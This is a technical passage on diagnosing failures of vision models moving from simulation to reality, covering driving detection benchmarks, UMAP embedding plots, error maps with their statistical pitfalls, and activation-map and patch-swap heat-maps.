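*WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026), a driving benchmark, makes this kind of comparison in more detail. It tests three detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes around vehicles and barriers in motorway work zones. CenterPoint uses LiDAR, a laser scanner, PETR uses cameras, and BEVFusion uses both. The real recordings come from one German construction site, by day and by night, about a week apart. The simulated recordings were made in CARLA, a driving simulator, and do not copy that site, so the benchmark has no paired real and simulated observations.

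The detection score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects and draws fewer false boxes. The other three columns describe the boxes that matched a real object. Size error is 0 when a box has exactly the right dimensions, and direction error is in radians.

| Scene | Detector | Detection score | Position error (m) | Size error | Direction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
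| Day | CenterPoint | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Day | PETR | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Day | BEVFusion | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Night | CenterPoint | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Night | PETR | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Night | BEVFusion | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Simulation | CenterPoint | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Simulation | PETR | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Simulation | BEVFusion | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

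All three detectors score higher in simulation, but their remaining errors differ. PETR's main error is in position, both in simulation and on real roads, as expected for a system that judges distance from camera images. BEVFusion detects almost every object in simulation, but its errors in size and direction are larger there than on real roads. A developer who looked only at the detection score would miss these differences.

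Xie and colleagues trained a separate model for each scene, so the rows for simulated scenes show how well a detector trained in CARLA works in CARLA. Another test in the paper comes closer to measuring the gap between simulation and the real world. Versions of CenterPoint trained only on simulated data scored 0.97 in simulation and 0.13 on the real road by day, and their direction error rose from about 3 degrees to about 61. But the location changed along with the switch to real data, so the switch may not account for the whole drop.

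The overall scores for day and night are also misleading because they cover different classes. The night score leaves out buses, motorcycles and pedestrians, which are too rare in the night recording, so CenterPoint seems to improve slightly at night, from 0.76 to 0.78. Across the four classes that both scores include (cars, trucks, trailers and barriers), its average falls from 0.89 by day to 0.78 by night. Most of that drop comes from trailers, and the night recording contains only 48 of them.

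The paper also describes a way to sort individual mistakes. A predicted box can have the wrong class, lie too far from an object of the right class, or have no matching object nearby. A real object without a box is a miss. For each frame, the method compares the detectors' F1 scores, which combine false boxes and misses into one number between 0 and 1. It flags frames where the best and worst detectors differ by more than 0.4, and frames where all three score below 0.3. Frames in the first group point to a weakness in one design. Xie and colleagues attribute the second group to difficult data, but the detectors share a training set, so a gap in that set could cause the same result. For robot policies, *Behavior Graphs* sorts recurring behaviours instead of boxes.

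The benchmark also includes two planners, UniAD and VAD, which choose the car's path. Their overall driving scores differed by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a single run over 85 simulated routes, so Xie and colleagues declined to rank them. The researchers reported that UniAD completed more of each route, while VAD committed fewer infractions.

### How UMAP draws an embedding plot

An embedding plot shows what happens inside a network, while scores and error types describe its outputs. Before the network produces an answer for an image, it computes a list of numbers, often several hundred, called an internal representation. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Sim2RealViz uses a method called UMAP to draw these points in two dimensions.

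UMAP first finds the k nearest neighbours of every point. It then gives each link from point i to a neighbour j a weight

w(i→j) = exp(−(d(i, j) − dᵢ) / σᵢ)

where d(i, j) is the distance between the two points and dᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. UMAP chooses σᵢ separately for each point so that the weights of its k links add up to log₂ k. Links to all other points have a weight of zero. After combining the two directions of each link, UMAP arranges the points on a flat surface by pulling linked points together and pushing each point away from others picked at random.

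The weights contain less information than the original distances. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. If every distance inside a cluster grows tenfold and the neighbours stay the same, σᵢ also grows tenfold, so the weights do not change. The weights also stay the same if two clusters with no links between them move twice as far apart.

Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, found that UMAP pushes points apart much more weakly than its published formula implies, and mostly reproduces which points are neighbours, not how close they are. When they inverted the positive weights for data from worm cells, so that the strongest links became the weakest, the plot looked much the same. They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points that already lay in a flat ring, starting from the correct picture, and UMAP shrank the width of the ring almost to a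 line.

### Colouring points by their counterparts

In Sim2RealViz's embedding plot, dots close together are images that the network represents similarly, and colour shows which images lie far from their simulated or real counterparts. A group of dots with the same strong colour is worth examining together, and selecting the group shows on the floor plan whether the images come from the same corridor.

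Jaunet and colleagues do not explain whether they measure that distance in the plot, in the full representation or between the predicted positions. The choice matters because the three can disagree. Suppose that the plotted representation h feeds directly into a final layer with weights W. The difference between the two predictions is then

W(h_real − h_sim)

The network has three outputs, so if h has 512 numbers, at least 509 independent directions of change in h don't affect the prediction. Two images can therefore have very different representations but the same predicted position. A small change in a sensitive direction, however, can move the prediction by metres.

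### Gaps, sizes and separate plots

A wide gap in a UMAP plot does not show that two groups are far apart in the original space, and a large cluster does not show that its images vary more. The closest formal result is for t-SNE, an older method that also tries to keep neighbours together. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any t-SNE plot with clear clusters could have come from strongly separated data or from data with almost no separation. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020), which presents a tool for checking such plots, lists clusters that appear when the input is random as a known problem.

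Two separate plots do not share coordinates. Each can come out rotated, mirrored or arranged differently, so a cluster that appears on the left for one variant and on the right for another may not have changed. For the same reason, the developer needs to run simulated and real images through UMAP together. Otherwise, the distance between a dot and its counterpart is meaningless.

Trained scientists often overlook these limits. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) counted 21,249 papers outside computer science, mathematics and engineering that cite such methods. They closely read 71 of these, from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The most common use, in 46 papers, was comparing several clusters. They report that researchers commonly interpret the distance between clusters in plots that do not preserve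 it, but they give no count. In one paper on mouse brains, researchers measured how far each group's points spread in a two-dimensional representation and drew conclusions from the differences, although the method can distort those distances. The review does not cover machine learning, so it does not show how often developers make the same mistakes.

### Emblaze

Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022) built *Emblaze*, a tool for comparing several representations of the same objects. It can use a version of UMAP that lays out all the representations together and penalises differences between the layouts. It then rotates and scales the plots to match as closely as possible. The user switches between the plots in one animated picture and watches the points move.

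A point can still move for no good reason, so Emblaze also draws a trail behind each one and makes it wider and darker according to

1 − |N_A ∩ N_B| / k

where N_A and N_B are the point's k nearest neighbours in the two original spaces. By default, k is 100. If 30 of an image's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, the value is 0.7. The trail's path comes from the plots, but its strength comes from the full data. This matters because the penalty on differences between layouts could hide a real change.

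Comparing neighbours also avoids a problem with comparing distances, which can change even when the model's predictions don't. In many networks, doubling a layer's outputs and halving the weights that follow changes no predictions. It doubles every distance in that layer, but each image keeps the same neighbours.

One researcher used Emblaze to compare five UMAP plots of a single model's representations of 1,500 pieces of mammogram images. Each UMAP run began from random starting positions. One piece labelled as a lesion appeared among the normal tissue in four of the five plots, and the researcher concluded that the label was probably wrong. A group of other pieces had one shape in three plots and a different shape in the other two, so a single plot would not have been enough to describe the group reliably.

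The evidence for Emblaze is limited to sessions with three experts, each lasting two to two and a half hours. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the sessions were not a full evaluation and did not compare Emblaze with another tool. All three experts found it useful but were at first confused by the coloured stripes that summarise how much a group changes between plots.

### Checks in the original space

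An embedding plot is most useful for raising a suspicion, which the developer can then check on the full representations.

| What the plot suggests | Check on the full representations |
|---|---|
| These images form a group | Compare each image's neighbours in the plot with its neighbours in the original space |
| Two groups are far apart | Compare distances between the groups with distances inside them |
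| One group is more varied | Compare the average distance between its images with that of the other group |
| The network separates simulated and real images | Train a classifier to tell them apart, and test it on a part of the building that it has not seen |
| Two variants organise the images differently | Compare neighbour lists between the variants, and between two training runs of the same variant |

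t-viSNE provides the first check by calculating how much the two sets of neighbours overlap. The classifier follows a suggestion by Cashman and colleagues, who point out that it can use all the information that a plot discards. With equal numbers of simulated and real images, an accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no usable difference. High accuracy shows that the representations differ, but not that the difference affects the predicted positions.

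The comparison between training runs gives a baseline for the last check. Suppose that two runs of vanilla with different seeds share an average of 42 of each image's 100 neighbours, and that vanilla and dataAug share 40. Changing the seed then changes almost as many neighbours as domain randomisation does, so a developer who saw only the second figure could overestimate the effect of domain randomisation.

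A group that passes these checks may still have nothing to do with the model's failures. The developer can check this by comparing the real errors inside the group with those outside it, using images from another drive. The developer picked the original images because they looked unusual, so reusing them would bias the comparison towards confirming the suspicion that the group is linked to failures.

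## Placing errors on a map

An error map shows each error on a floor plan or street map, at the place where the camera recorded the input. Many causes of failure, such as a closed door, a dark corridor or an unusual junction, are tied to a location, so a map can show a cluster of errors that a list of scores would not. It can also make errors that occurred by chance look as if the location caused them.

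### Two modes of one floor plan

The floor plan in Sim2RealViz can show the true positions alone, coloured by a distance ("color" mode), or together with both predictions ("full" mode).

Jaunet and colleagues describe the distance in color mode in two ways. In one sentence, the colour shows how far apart the simulated and real predictions are, which is the prediction gap. In another, it encodes "performance differences" between simulation and reality, which suggests subtracting one error from the other. If the model places the simulated image 3 metres too far west and the real image 3 metres too far east, the prediction gap is 6 metres, but the difference between the errors is zero. The first description is more specific, so the colour most likely shows the prediction gap.

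A map of the prediction gap alone can suggest the wrong cause. Suppose a network gets every simulated image right but predicts the middle of the office for every real one. The gap at each point is the distance from that point to the middle. In the 22-metre office, it would be zero in the centre, 11 metres halfway along each outer wall and more than 15 metres in the corners. The map would show rings of colour, and a developer might conclude that light from the windows causes the errors. In full mode, all the real predictions would appear at one spot, which would make the fault obvious.

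The vanilla network had a milder version of this problem. It placed many real images from the right half of the office in the left half. Color mode can show that there are errors in the right half, but only full mode shows where the network placed those images.

Color mode also hides areas that the model never learned, because the gap stays small when both predictions are wrong in the same way. Two floor plans side by side, one coloured by simulated error and the other by real error, would reveal these areas. Full mode contains the same information but draws three marks per image, or 1,500 marks for 500 images, so it works best on a small selection.

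### Combining selections

A selection in any of the charts or on the floor plan narrows all the other views to the selected images. Users can combine selections with three set operations: union, intersection and complement. With limits chosen here for illustration, the query for images in one corridor that are poor in simulation and good in reality is

{simulated error > 1 m} ∩ {real error < 0.5 m} ∩ {true position in the corridor}

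Suppose the corridor has 400 images, of which 40 are poor in simulation and 240 are good in reality. If the two properties were unrelated, about 24 images would have both (40 × 240 / 400). If the query returns only 6, then 34 of the 40 images that are poor in simulation are not good in reality either, so the corridor is probably hard to recognise in both settings.

A result of 38 would be odd, because a model trained only on simulated images has no obvious reason to do better on real ones. The first thing to check is whether the pairs are correctly aligned. A variant with extra training on real images, however, could have learned details that the scan lacks, such as a sign on the wall.

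Swapping "simulated" and "real" in the first two conditions finds the failures of transfer. The complement of "good in reality" needs care because it includes images with an error of 0.7 metres as well as those with an error of 7 metres.

Sim2RealViz also has a filter that keeps the 15% of images with the worst real-world predictions. In the office, it left only images from the right-hand corridor, whichever variant the user chose. But the filter always returns 15% of the images, even for a model whose largest error is 20 cm, so an error limit in metres is better for deciding whether there is a problem.

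### Driving errors in New York

*Geo-Context Aware Study of Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Models and Spatial Video Data* (Jamonnak, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that maps errors across a whole city. It uses 12,000 dashcam clips, which the paper calls trips, from New York and its suburbs. Each clip lasts 40 seconds and includes GPS positions and a record of the human driver's actions. The team took three frames a second, which gives 1.44 million frames (12,000 × 40 × 3), the same as the number of predictions the paper reports.

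Three networks predict the driver's action on each frame from four options: go straight, slow or stop, turn left, and turn right. A network makes an error when its prediction differs from the driver's action. TCNN1 uses a single frame, while CNN-LSTM and FCN-LSTM also use the preceding few seconds. The tool has no simulated images, so it cannot measure a simulation gap.

Software assigns each frame to a street segment and a postcode area. The tool then averages two measures over trips, streets and postcodes. Accuracy is the share of frames on which the network chose the driver's action. Perplexity measures how uncertain the network was over the previous seven frames:

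perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log G(i_k, a_k))

where n is the number of frames and G(i_k, a_k) is the probability that the network gave to its chosen action a_k on frame i_k. A network that gives its choice a probability of 0.9 every time has a perplexity of 1.11. One that spreads its probability evenly over the four actions has a perplexity of 4. As the paper defines it, the formula does not involve the driver's action, so a network that is confidently wrong also gets a low value.

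Users can look up the accuracy for a condition, such as snow or night, or choose a level of accuracy and see where those trips took place. Another table counts how often each combination of right and wrong answers from the three networks occurs. Choosing a row shows the matching frames on the map beside thumbnails of the video. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so the software picks the thumbnails that differ most from each other.

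Jamonnak and colleagues demonstrate the tool in three use cases. The first begins with the whole city, where all three networks were uncertain in tunnels and TCNN1 had relatively low accuracy in car parks. Around LaGuardia airport, accuracy was low in snow. Filtering for snow returned two trips, and one row of the table had ten frames that only TCNN1 got wrong. Jamonnak and colleagues suggest that snow at the roadside may have affected TCNN1. But ten frames can come from about three seconds of driving, and two trips are too few to separate the effect of snow from anything else that affected those trips.

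The second case starts from trips with an accuracy below 50%, most of which were in lower Manhattan. Jamonnak and colleagues link this to the area's complicated streets, tall buildings and many pedestrians. But they also report that most of the footage comes from Manhattan, so most of the bad trips would be there even if the networks did equally well everywhere. Comparing the share of trips in each area that fall below 50% would account for this imbalance.

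Among the selected trips in lower Manhattan, all three networks were wrong at 146 locations and all three were right at 40. The user had filtered for trips with low accuracy, so the excess of wrong answers is unsurprising. The video is more informative. In one clip, stopped traffic at a junction is just starting to move, and the driver goes ahead while the networks predict slowing or stopping.

The third case is a single trip at night. A car ahead brakes, and the driver continues at about 5.5 miles an hour, while all three networks choose to slow or stop. The tool counts three errors, although slowing down may have been the safer choice. If drivers in some areas habitually follow closely, a cautious network will have low accuracy there, and the map will show that it performs badly in those areas.

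The maps may also understate the networks' errors, because some of the mapped frames may have been in the training data. The paper states that the networks were trained on New York videos from the same collection, and it describes no separate set of test trips.

Five experts reviewed the tool in individual online sessions of one to two hours. Two worked on machine learning in engineering and three on cities and geography. All five found it very useful. They particularly liked studying errors by time of day and weather, and one praised being able to examine any part of the city. They also asked for pedestrian detection, traffic data, a way to upload their own data and more help interpreting the causes of poor performance. The experts gave these opinions after a demonstration and a trial, and they did not have to find a known fault.

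### Detections in impossible places

A map can sometimes expose an error without any reference answer. *ARGUS* (Castelo, Rulff and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for developers of augmented-reality assistants, which use a headset to guide someone through a physical task. The paper's example is a cook following a recipe. An object detector draws boxes around things in the headset's video, and the tool combines each box with the depth reading to calculate where the object's centre is in the room. It then draws these centres in a three-dimensional scan of the kitchen.

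In one recording, the detector reported a cutting board with high confidence throughout. The board never moved, but its detections formed two clusters at opposite ends of the table. The video showed that one cluster consisted of false detections, in which the detector had drawn a box around almost the entire view.

The detections of a tortilla also formed two clusters, but for a different reason. One cluster came from the tortilla the cook was using and the other from a bag of tortillas. The detector had no separate category for the bag, so the remedy was to add one to its vocabulary. The positions looked much the same in both cases, so a developer had to watch the video to tell the causes apart.

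This check depends on knowing that the kitchen had only one cutting board and that it did not move. A kitchen with two boards would correctly produce two clusters. The floor plan in Sim2RealViz allows a similar check, because the dataAug network sometimes placed the robot in an area the robot cannot reach, and such a prediction must be wrong regardless of the reference position.

### Places with few images

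An error map usually shows a rate for each place, and the same rate can rest on very different amounts of evidence. A place with 3 failures in 5 images and a place with 120 failures in 200 both have a failure rate of 60% and get the same colour. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the data:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of images and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 23–88% for the first place and 53–67% for the second.

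On a map coloured by failure rate, the places with the fewest images tend to have the most extreme colours. Suppose the true failure rate is 20% everywhere and the map has 100 places with five independent images each. About six places will show a failure rate of 60% or more, and about 33 will show no failures. A developer who starts with the places showing the highest failure rates will often be looking at those with the least data.

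Developers can fix this by printing the count and the interval beside each rate, or by fading the colour where the interval is wide. The count should reflect independent observations. If the 200 images come from ten passes through a corridor, with 20 frames in each and a correlation of 0.8 between errors in the same pass, they carry about as much information as 12 independent images. The interval then widens from 53–67% to about 34–82%.

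### Where the boundaries run

Averaging errors by area makes the pattern depend on how someone drew the areas. On a street of four blocks with 100 frames in each, a network might be wrong on 10, 40, 40 and 10 frames. Splitting the street into two halves gives an error rate of 25% in both, while grouping the two middle blocks gives 40% in the middle and 10% at each end.

| Division of the street | Error rate in each area |
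|---|---|
| Blocks 1–2 and 3–4 | 25%, 25% |
| Block 1 and blocks 2–4 | 10%, 30% |
| Block 1, blocks 2–3 and block 4 | 10%, 40%, 10% |

The first map shows no problem area, the second shows one end of the street as worse, and the third shows the middle as worse. All three are correct averages of the same frames. The pattern changes with how the street is divided, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem.

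Postcodes exist for delivering mail, so their boundaries need not follow the conditions that matter to a driving model. A postcode can combine a quiet residential street with a motorway slip road. Rooms in an office are more natural units, but treating a long corridor as one unit can still hide a high error rate beside one door.

A developer can test a pattern by dividing the area differently, for example by moving a grid half a cell sideways, and checking whether the pattern remains. The New York tool already averages by both street and postcode, which makes a rough version of this check easy. It also lets users draw an area of any shape. If they draw it around a group of errors they have already seen, its error rate will be high however the errors arose. They need to settle on the outline first and then calculate the rate from other trips.

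### Place, light and route

A place can look difficult because of when or how the vehicle drove there. In the following example, a network is wrong on 40% of frames at night and 10% by day on each of two streets.

| Street | Errors at night | Errors by day | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 150 | 5 of 50 | 32.5% |
| B | 20 of 50 | 15 of 150 | 17.5% |

On a map of overall error rates, street A looks nearly twice as bad as street B only because more of its frames are from nighttime.

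Developers can correct for this by comparing places under matched conditions, in this case with one map for day and another for night. The New York tool can filter frames by time of day, weather and type of street. However, each filter reduces the number of frames and may leave a sample as small as the two snowy trips near the airport.

An indoor robot's route can also make a map of its errors misleading. If the robot always reaches the right-hand corridor last, late in the afternoon, its errors there may come from the low sun. If it always drives down the corridor in one direction, the map shows only how the model performs on the view in that direction. The developer can drive the route in reverse, or at another time of day, and see whether the errors stay in the same place.

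Pairing real observations with simulated ones removes part of the problem. A place that is hard because of its layout, such as a corridor of identical doors, should have a high simulated error too, so comparing the two errors accounts for some of that difficulty. The comparison does not account for the light on the day of the drive. The New York tool has no simulated counterparts, so it can't make this comparison.

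Some failures have little to do with place. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) presents a method that groups failures by kind. From 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses, it produced groups such as rear-end collisions, unsafe lane changes and violations of right of way at junctions, and rarer ones such as poor visibility. People were driving the cars, so the test shows that the method can organise such footage, but not that it finds a driving model's failures. A developer could also plot each group on a map. If a group's failures occur all over the city, the cause is more likely to be a manoeuvre or a condition than a place.

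### Colour scales

Colours can create edges that are not in the data. Sim2RealViz uses turbo, a rainbow scale that runs from dark blue through green and yellow to red. Jaunet and colleagues chose it to make high values stand out. If the error rises steadily from 2 to 3 metres along a corridor, and the scale runs from 0 to 4 metres, one end looks green and the other orange, so the corridor seems to have two zones with a border between them. Sorting values into bands has a similar effect. The New York tool groups accuracy into bands of ten percentage points for searches, which puts 69% and 71% in different bands but 61% and 69% in the same one.

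A map can also mislead if the software stretches the colour scale to fit the values on each map, because the largest value is then always red. A variant with errors of up to 30 cm has as much red on its map as one with errors of up to 10 metres. Sim2RealViz rescales the colours this way when it projects heat-maps onto the floor plan.

A single hue that gets steadily darker is better for comparing variants, with limits fixed in metres and the same for every map. The limits can come from the task. If the robot needs to know its position to within half a metre to pass through a door, the colour should change visibly at half a metre, so that the edge shows where the error becomes too large for the door.

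### Searching many places

A developer who scans a map for bad places is running many tests at once. Suppose a map has 100 equally difficult places, and the developer tests each one at the 5% level to see whether it is worse than average. About five will appear worse by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

Filters quickly increase the number of tests. The New York tool can filter by three times of day, six types of street and six types of weather, which makes 108 combinations for each network in a single area. A user who tries them all will probably find a few that look alarming, even if none of the conditions affects the network.

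One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 100 places, the threshold becomes 0.05%. The correction keeps the probability of any false alarm at 5% or less, but makes moderate problems hard to detect, particularly in places with few images.

Developers can instead use the map to choose candidate places and test those on a new drive. If the first drive produces five false alarms and the second tests only those five places at the 5% level, an average of 0.25 will be flagged again. The new drive should be in different light and along a different route, or it will repeat whatever confounded the first one.

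Developers also need to run the old model on images from the new drive. Suppose again that the true failure rate is 20% in all 100 places, this time with 20 independent images in each. The ten places that look worst will have an average measured failure rate of about 36%. On a new drive, the measured rate in those ten places will fall back to around 20% even if nobody has changed anything. A developer who retrained the model in between and tested only the new version would see the failure rate drop by almost half and probably credit the retraining. Running both versions on the new images shows how much of the drop is due to retraining.

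## How heat-maps link an error to parts of an image

An error map can show a developer which corridor a model fails in, but anything the camera sees there could be the cause. To narrow the search, Sim2RealViz overlays heat-maps on the images from a chosen spot. It offers three types, which are an activation map, a patch swap and a feature distance. Each is calculated differently, so a bright doorway means something different in each.

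### Activation maps

The convolutional part of a network ends in a stack of feature maps. Each is a small grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. To make an activation map, Jaunet and colleagues multiply these grids by the weights of the network's last fully connected layer, which produces the three outputs. They then stretch the result to the size of the image and colour it. For the coordinate x, the calculation is

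M_x(i, j) = Σ w_k A_k(i, j)

where A_k(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, w_k is the weight that links this feature map to x, and the sum runs over all the feature maps.

The idea comes from class activation mapping, a method for image classifiers. As *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (2023) explains, the original method works only for networks that pool each feature map into a single number and feed those numbers into one fully connected layer. If the pooling takes an average, the output is the average of the activation map plus a constant:

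x = b + (1/N) Σ M_x(i, j)

where N is the number of cells and b is the constant. *Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same sum to split a classifier's score among the parts of its input. For a localisation network, each cell's share is a number of metres, and a bright region is one that adds a lot to the coordinate. The coordinate may be right or wrong.

Jaunet and colleagues used activation maps to study the left-hand corridor, where many predictions on real images were good. The heat lay along the boundary between a wall and a strip of wooden floor that only this corridor has. They concluded that the model seems to have learned to tell the corridors apart. The map supports only the narrower claim that features near the boundary contributed strongly to the output. Those features could be responding to the wood or to the edge between floor and wall, which the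 other corridor also has.

### Separate maps for position and heading

The network has three outputs, each with its own weights, so a single image has three activation maps. Sim2RealViz shows only one map, and Jaunet and colleagues do not explain how they combine the three. The following example shows why the method of combining them matters. It gives the contributions of four regions to a predicted position, in metres, with positive x pointing east and positive y north.

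| Region | Contribution to x | Contribution to y | x and y added | Length of the combined push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | +6 | −1 | 5 | 6.1 |
| Window | −5 | 0 | −5 | 5.0 |
| Edge of the floor | +3 | −3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Ceiling | 0 | +1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The edge of the floor moves the prediction by 4.2 metres, but adding the heat-maps for x and y gives it a heat of zero because its effects on the two coordinates cancel. Using the length of the combined shift in x and y avoids this. Heading still needs its own map, because degrees cannot be added to metres.

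Discarding negative values causes another problem. Class activation methods commonly set them to zero to keep only features with a positive influence on the class, as *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) describes. That makes sense for a classifier, where a negative value is evidence against the class. When a model predicts a coordinate, a negative value only means that the feature moves the prediction further west. Setting negative values to zero in the map for x would erase the window, even though it moves the prediction almost as far as the door does.

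The result would also depend on which wall the developers measured x from. Measuring from the east wall instead of the west wall would change the sign of every contribution to x. The window would then be the only bright region and the door would disappear, although the network would still place the robot in the same spot. A map for a coordinate therefore needs one colour for each direction, such as blue for west and red for east, and a neutral colour at zero.

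When the maps keep the sign of each contribution, a developer can subtract the simulated image's map from the real image's map. If the door contributes +6 metres to the predicted x coordinate in the real image and +1 metre in the simulated one, it accounts for 5 metres of the difference between the two predictions. In a network with average pooling and one final layer, the differences across the whole image add up exactly to the gap between the two predicted x coordinates, a total that a developer can't get by comparing two coloured overlays by eye.

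### Coarse cells

An activation map has only as many cells as the feature maps it is computed from. If a network halves the width and height of a 256-by-256-pixel image five times, the final grid has 8 by 8 cells, each 32 pixels wide. For a camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view, one cell covers about 72 cm of the width of a wall five metres away, so a cell containing a fire extinguisher would also contain much of the wall around it.

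Enlarging the heat-map's grid to the size of the image smooths the colours but adds no detail, so the outline of a bright patch does not match the outline of an object. Every convolution also mixes in neighbouring pixels, so each cell depends on a wider area of the image than it covers, and a bright patch beside a door can be caused by the door itself.

### One weight for a whole feature map

Many networks do not average their feature maps before the final layer, so later methods choose the weights differently. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) describes several methods that still use a weighted sum. Grad-CAM, the best known, calculates how much a small change in each cell would change the output and averages these gradients over the feature map. Ablation-CAM switches off one feature map at a time and records how much the score drops.

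Some heat-map methods give each feature map a single weight, even if the network's output depends more on some parts of that map than others. Suppose a feature map has two cells, and only the upper one affects the output. If the gradients are 0.8 in the upper cell and 0 in the lower one, the weight is their average, 0.4. The method multiplies this weight by the feature's value in each cell. If those values are 1 in the upper cell and 5 in the lower one, the heat is 0.4 and 2.0, so the heat-map is brightest in the cell that doesn't affect the output.

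Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, produced this effect in a trained image classifier. They permanently cut the connections from the lower nine of the 14 rows in its final feature maps, so the bottom 54 of an image's 224 pixel rows could not affect the output. The classifier still worked reasonably well. Its top five guesses included the correct label for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for an uncut version.

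They then made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal at the top and another of the same kind in the invisible strip. To measure the misplaced heat, they took the square root of the sum of the squared heat values in the strip and divided it by the same measure for the whole image. The result was about 0.22 for Grad-CAM and more than 0.5 for EigenCAM. Evenly spread heat would give 0.49, since the strip covers 24% of the image. Grad-CAM therefore put less heat in the strip than an even spread would, though still a noticeable amount, and EigenCAM put slightly more.

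HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient, showed no heat in the strip. It also left the bottom 61% of the image blank, although only the bottom 24% has no effect on the output. Pixels in between can influence the output through neighbouring cells, so a blank area in a HiResCAM map does not prove that its pixels have no effect.

The accuracy of Sim2RealViz's heat-maps depends on the network's final layers. If the network averages each feature map and then applies one fully connected layer, using a single weight per map gives an exact breakdown of the output. Jaunet and colleagues do not specify this part of the network, so their heat-maps may be exact, or they may be approximations that highlight the wrong parts of the image. Many recent robot policies have no final convolutional layer, and developers study them with attention maps or random-masking scores instead.

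### When covering a region gives a different answer

Even a sensible activation map does not show how changing a region would affect the model's output. Galdi and Giot compared the two in *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization*, using a pedestrian detector and drone footage. They averaged Ablation-CAM maps over many pedestrians and found most of the heat on the legs. They then covered parts of each body with its average colour and measured the detector's average precision, which is higher when it finds more people with fewer false boxes.

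| Covered region | Share of body height | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.5% |
| Head | One eighth | 82.0% |
| Legs | One quarter | 79.8% |
| Lower half | One half | 68.4% |
| Upper half | One half | 35.3% |

Covering the upper half impaired detection far more than covering the lower half, which includes the legs. The halves are equally tall, so the size of the patch does not explain the difference. When Galdi and Giot covered the lower parts of the body, the heat moved to the upper body, which suggests that the detector can use other cues when the legs are hidden.

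### Patch swaps

Covering part of an image with grey is a common test called occlusion. It shows whether a network relies on a region, but the grey patch removes everything there, including parts that look the same in simulation and in reality. Jaunet and colleagues replace a patch of the real image with the matching patch of the simulated one instead, which removes only the differences between the two. The score for patch q is

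S(q) = ‖p_real − p\*‖ − ‖p_q − p\*‖

The first term is the real error defined earlier, and the second is the error after the swap changes the prediction to p_q. If a swap cuts the error from 3.0 to 1.2 metres, it scores 1.8. A positive score means the model does better when this part of the view looks as it did in simulation, and a negative score means it does worse.

Red means different things on different maps. In the occlusion maps that Jaunet and colleagues describe, blue marks patches that bring the prediction closer to the reference position, and red marks the others. If their patch swap uses the same colours, its suspicious areas are blue, whereas the strongest areas on the activation map are red.

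The score also misses some large movements of the prediction. If a swap moves the prediction from 3 metres west of the reference position to 3 metres east of it, the error is unchanged and the score is zero, even though the prediction moved 6 metres. Recording the distance between p_real and p_q would reveal such movements.

The patches measure 40 by 40 pixels and form a 6 by 6 grid. Jaunet and colleagues tried sizes from 2 to 128 pixels and chose this one mainly for speed, because the heat-map has to appear within a second when the user hovers over a point. A full grid takes 36 runs of the network, while patches of 2 by 2 pixels would take 16,384. The 40-pixel size isn't based on the size of objects such as doors or bicycles, so a developer investigating an important failure can use a finer grid and let it run for longer. The grid spans only 240 of the image's 256 pixels in each direction,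 so about 12% of the image is never swapped unless the tool spaces or stretches the patches.

### Swapping colour and depth separately

The network receives colour and depth, and Sim2RealViz can swap either alone. Suppose the real error is 3.0 metres. Swapping the colour of a patch reduces it only to 2.9, but swapping the depth reduces it to 1.2. The developer would then check the depth camera or the shape of the scene before adjusting the lighting.

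A depth score does not by itself show that the sensor is faulty, because a closed door also changes the depth readings. Swapping only the depth at that spot would combine the colours of a closed door with the distances of the open room behind it. No real place looks like that, and the network may respond to the mismatch. A third test that swaps colour and depth together helps, because the colours and distances in the patch then at least match each other.

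### Two causes at once

Swapping one patch at a time can miss a cause. Suppose someone has closed a door and moved a cabinet since the scan, and either change alone would make the network choose the wrong corridor. The error is 3.0 metres if at least one change is visible and 0.5 metres otherwise. Swapping only the door patch leaves the cabinet visible, so the error stays at 3.0 metres and the door patch scores zero. The cabinet patch scores zero for the same reason. The heat-map is therefore blank at both places, although the two changes together cause 2.5 metres of error.

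Testing all pairs of patches would find this, but 36 patches form 630 pairs, and testing larger combinations quickly becomes impractical. Developers can run fewer tests by first swapping large areas, such as half the image, and then dividing any half whose swap reduces the error.

Swapping in the opposite direction also helps. Jaunet (2022), in *Deep Learning Interpretability with Visual Analytics*, calls the method domain occlusion and also describes placing a patch of the real image in the simulated one. In the example, the simulated image starts with an error of 0.5 metres, and adding either the closed door or the moved cabinet raises it to 3.0 metres, so both show up clearly.

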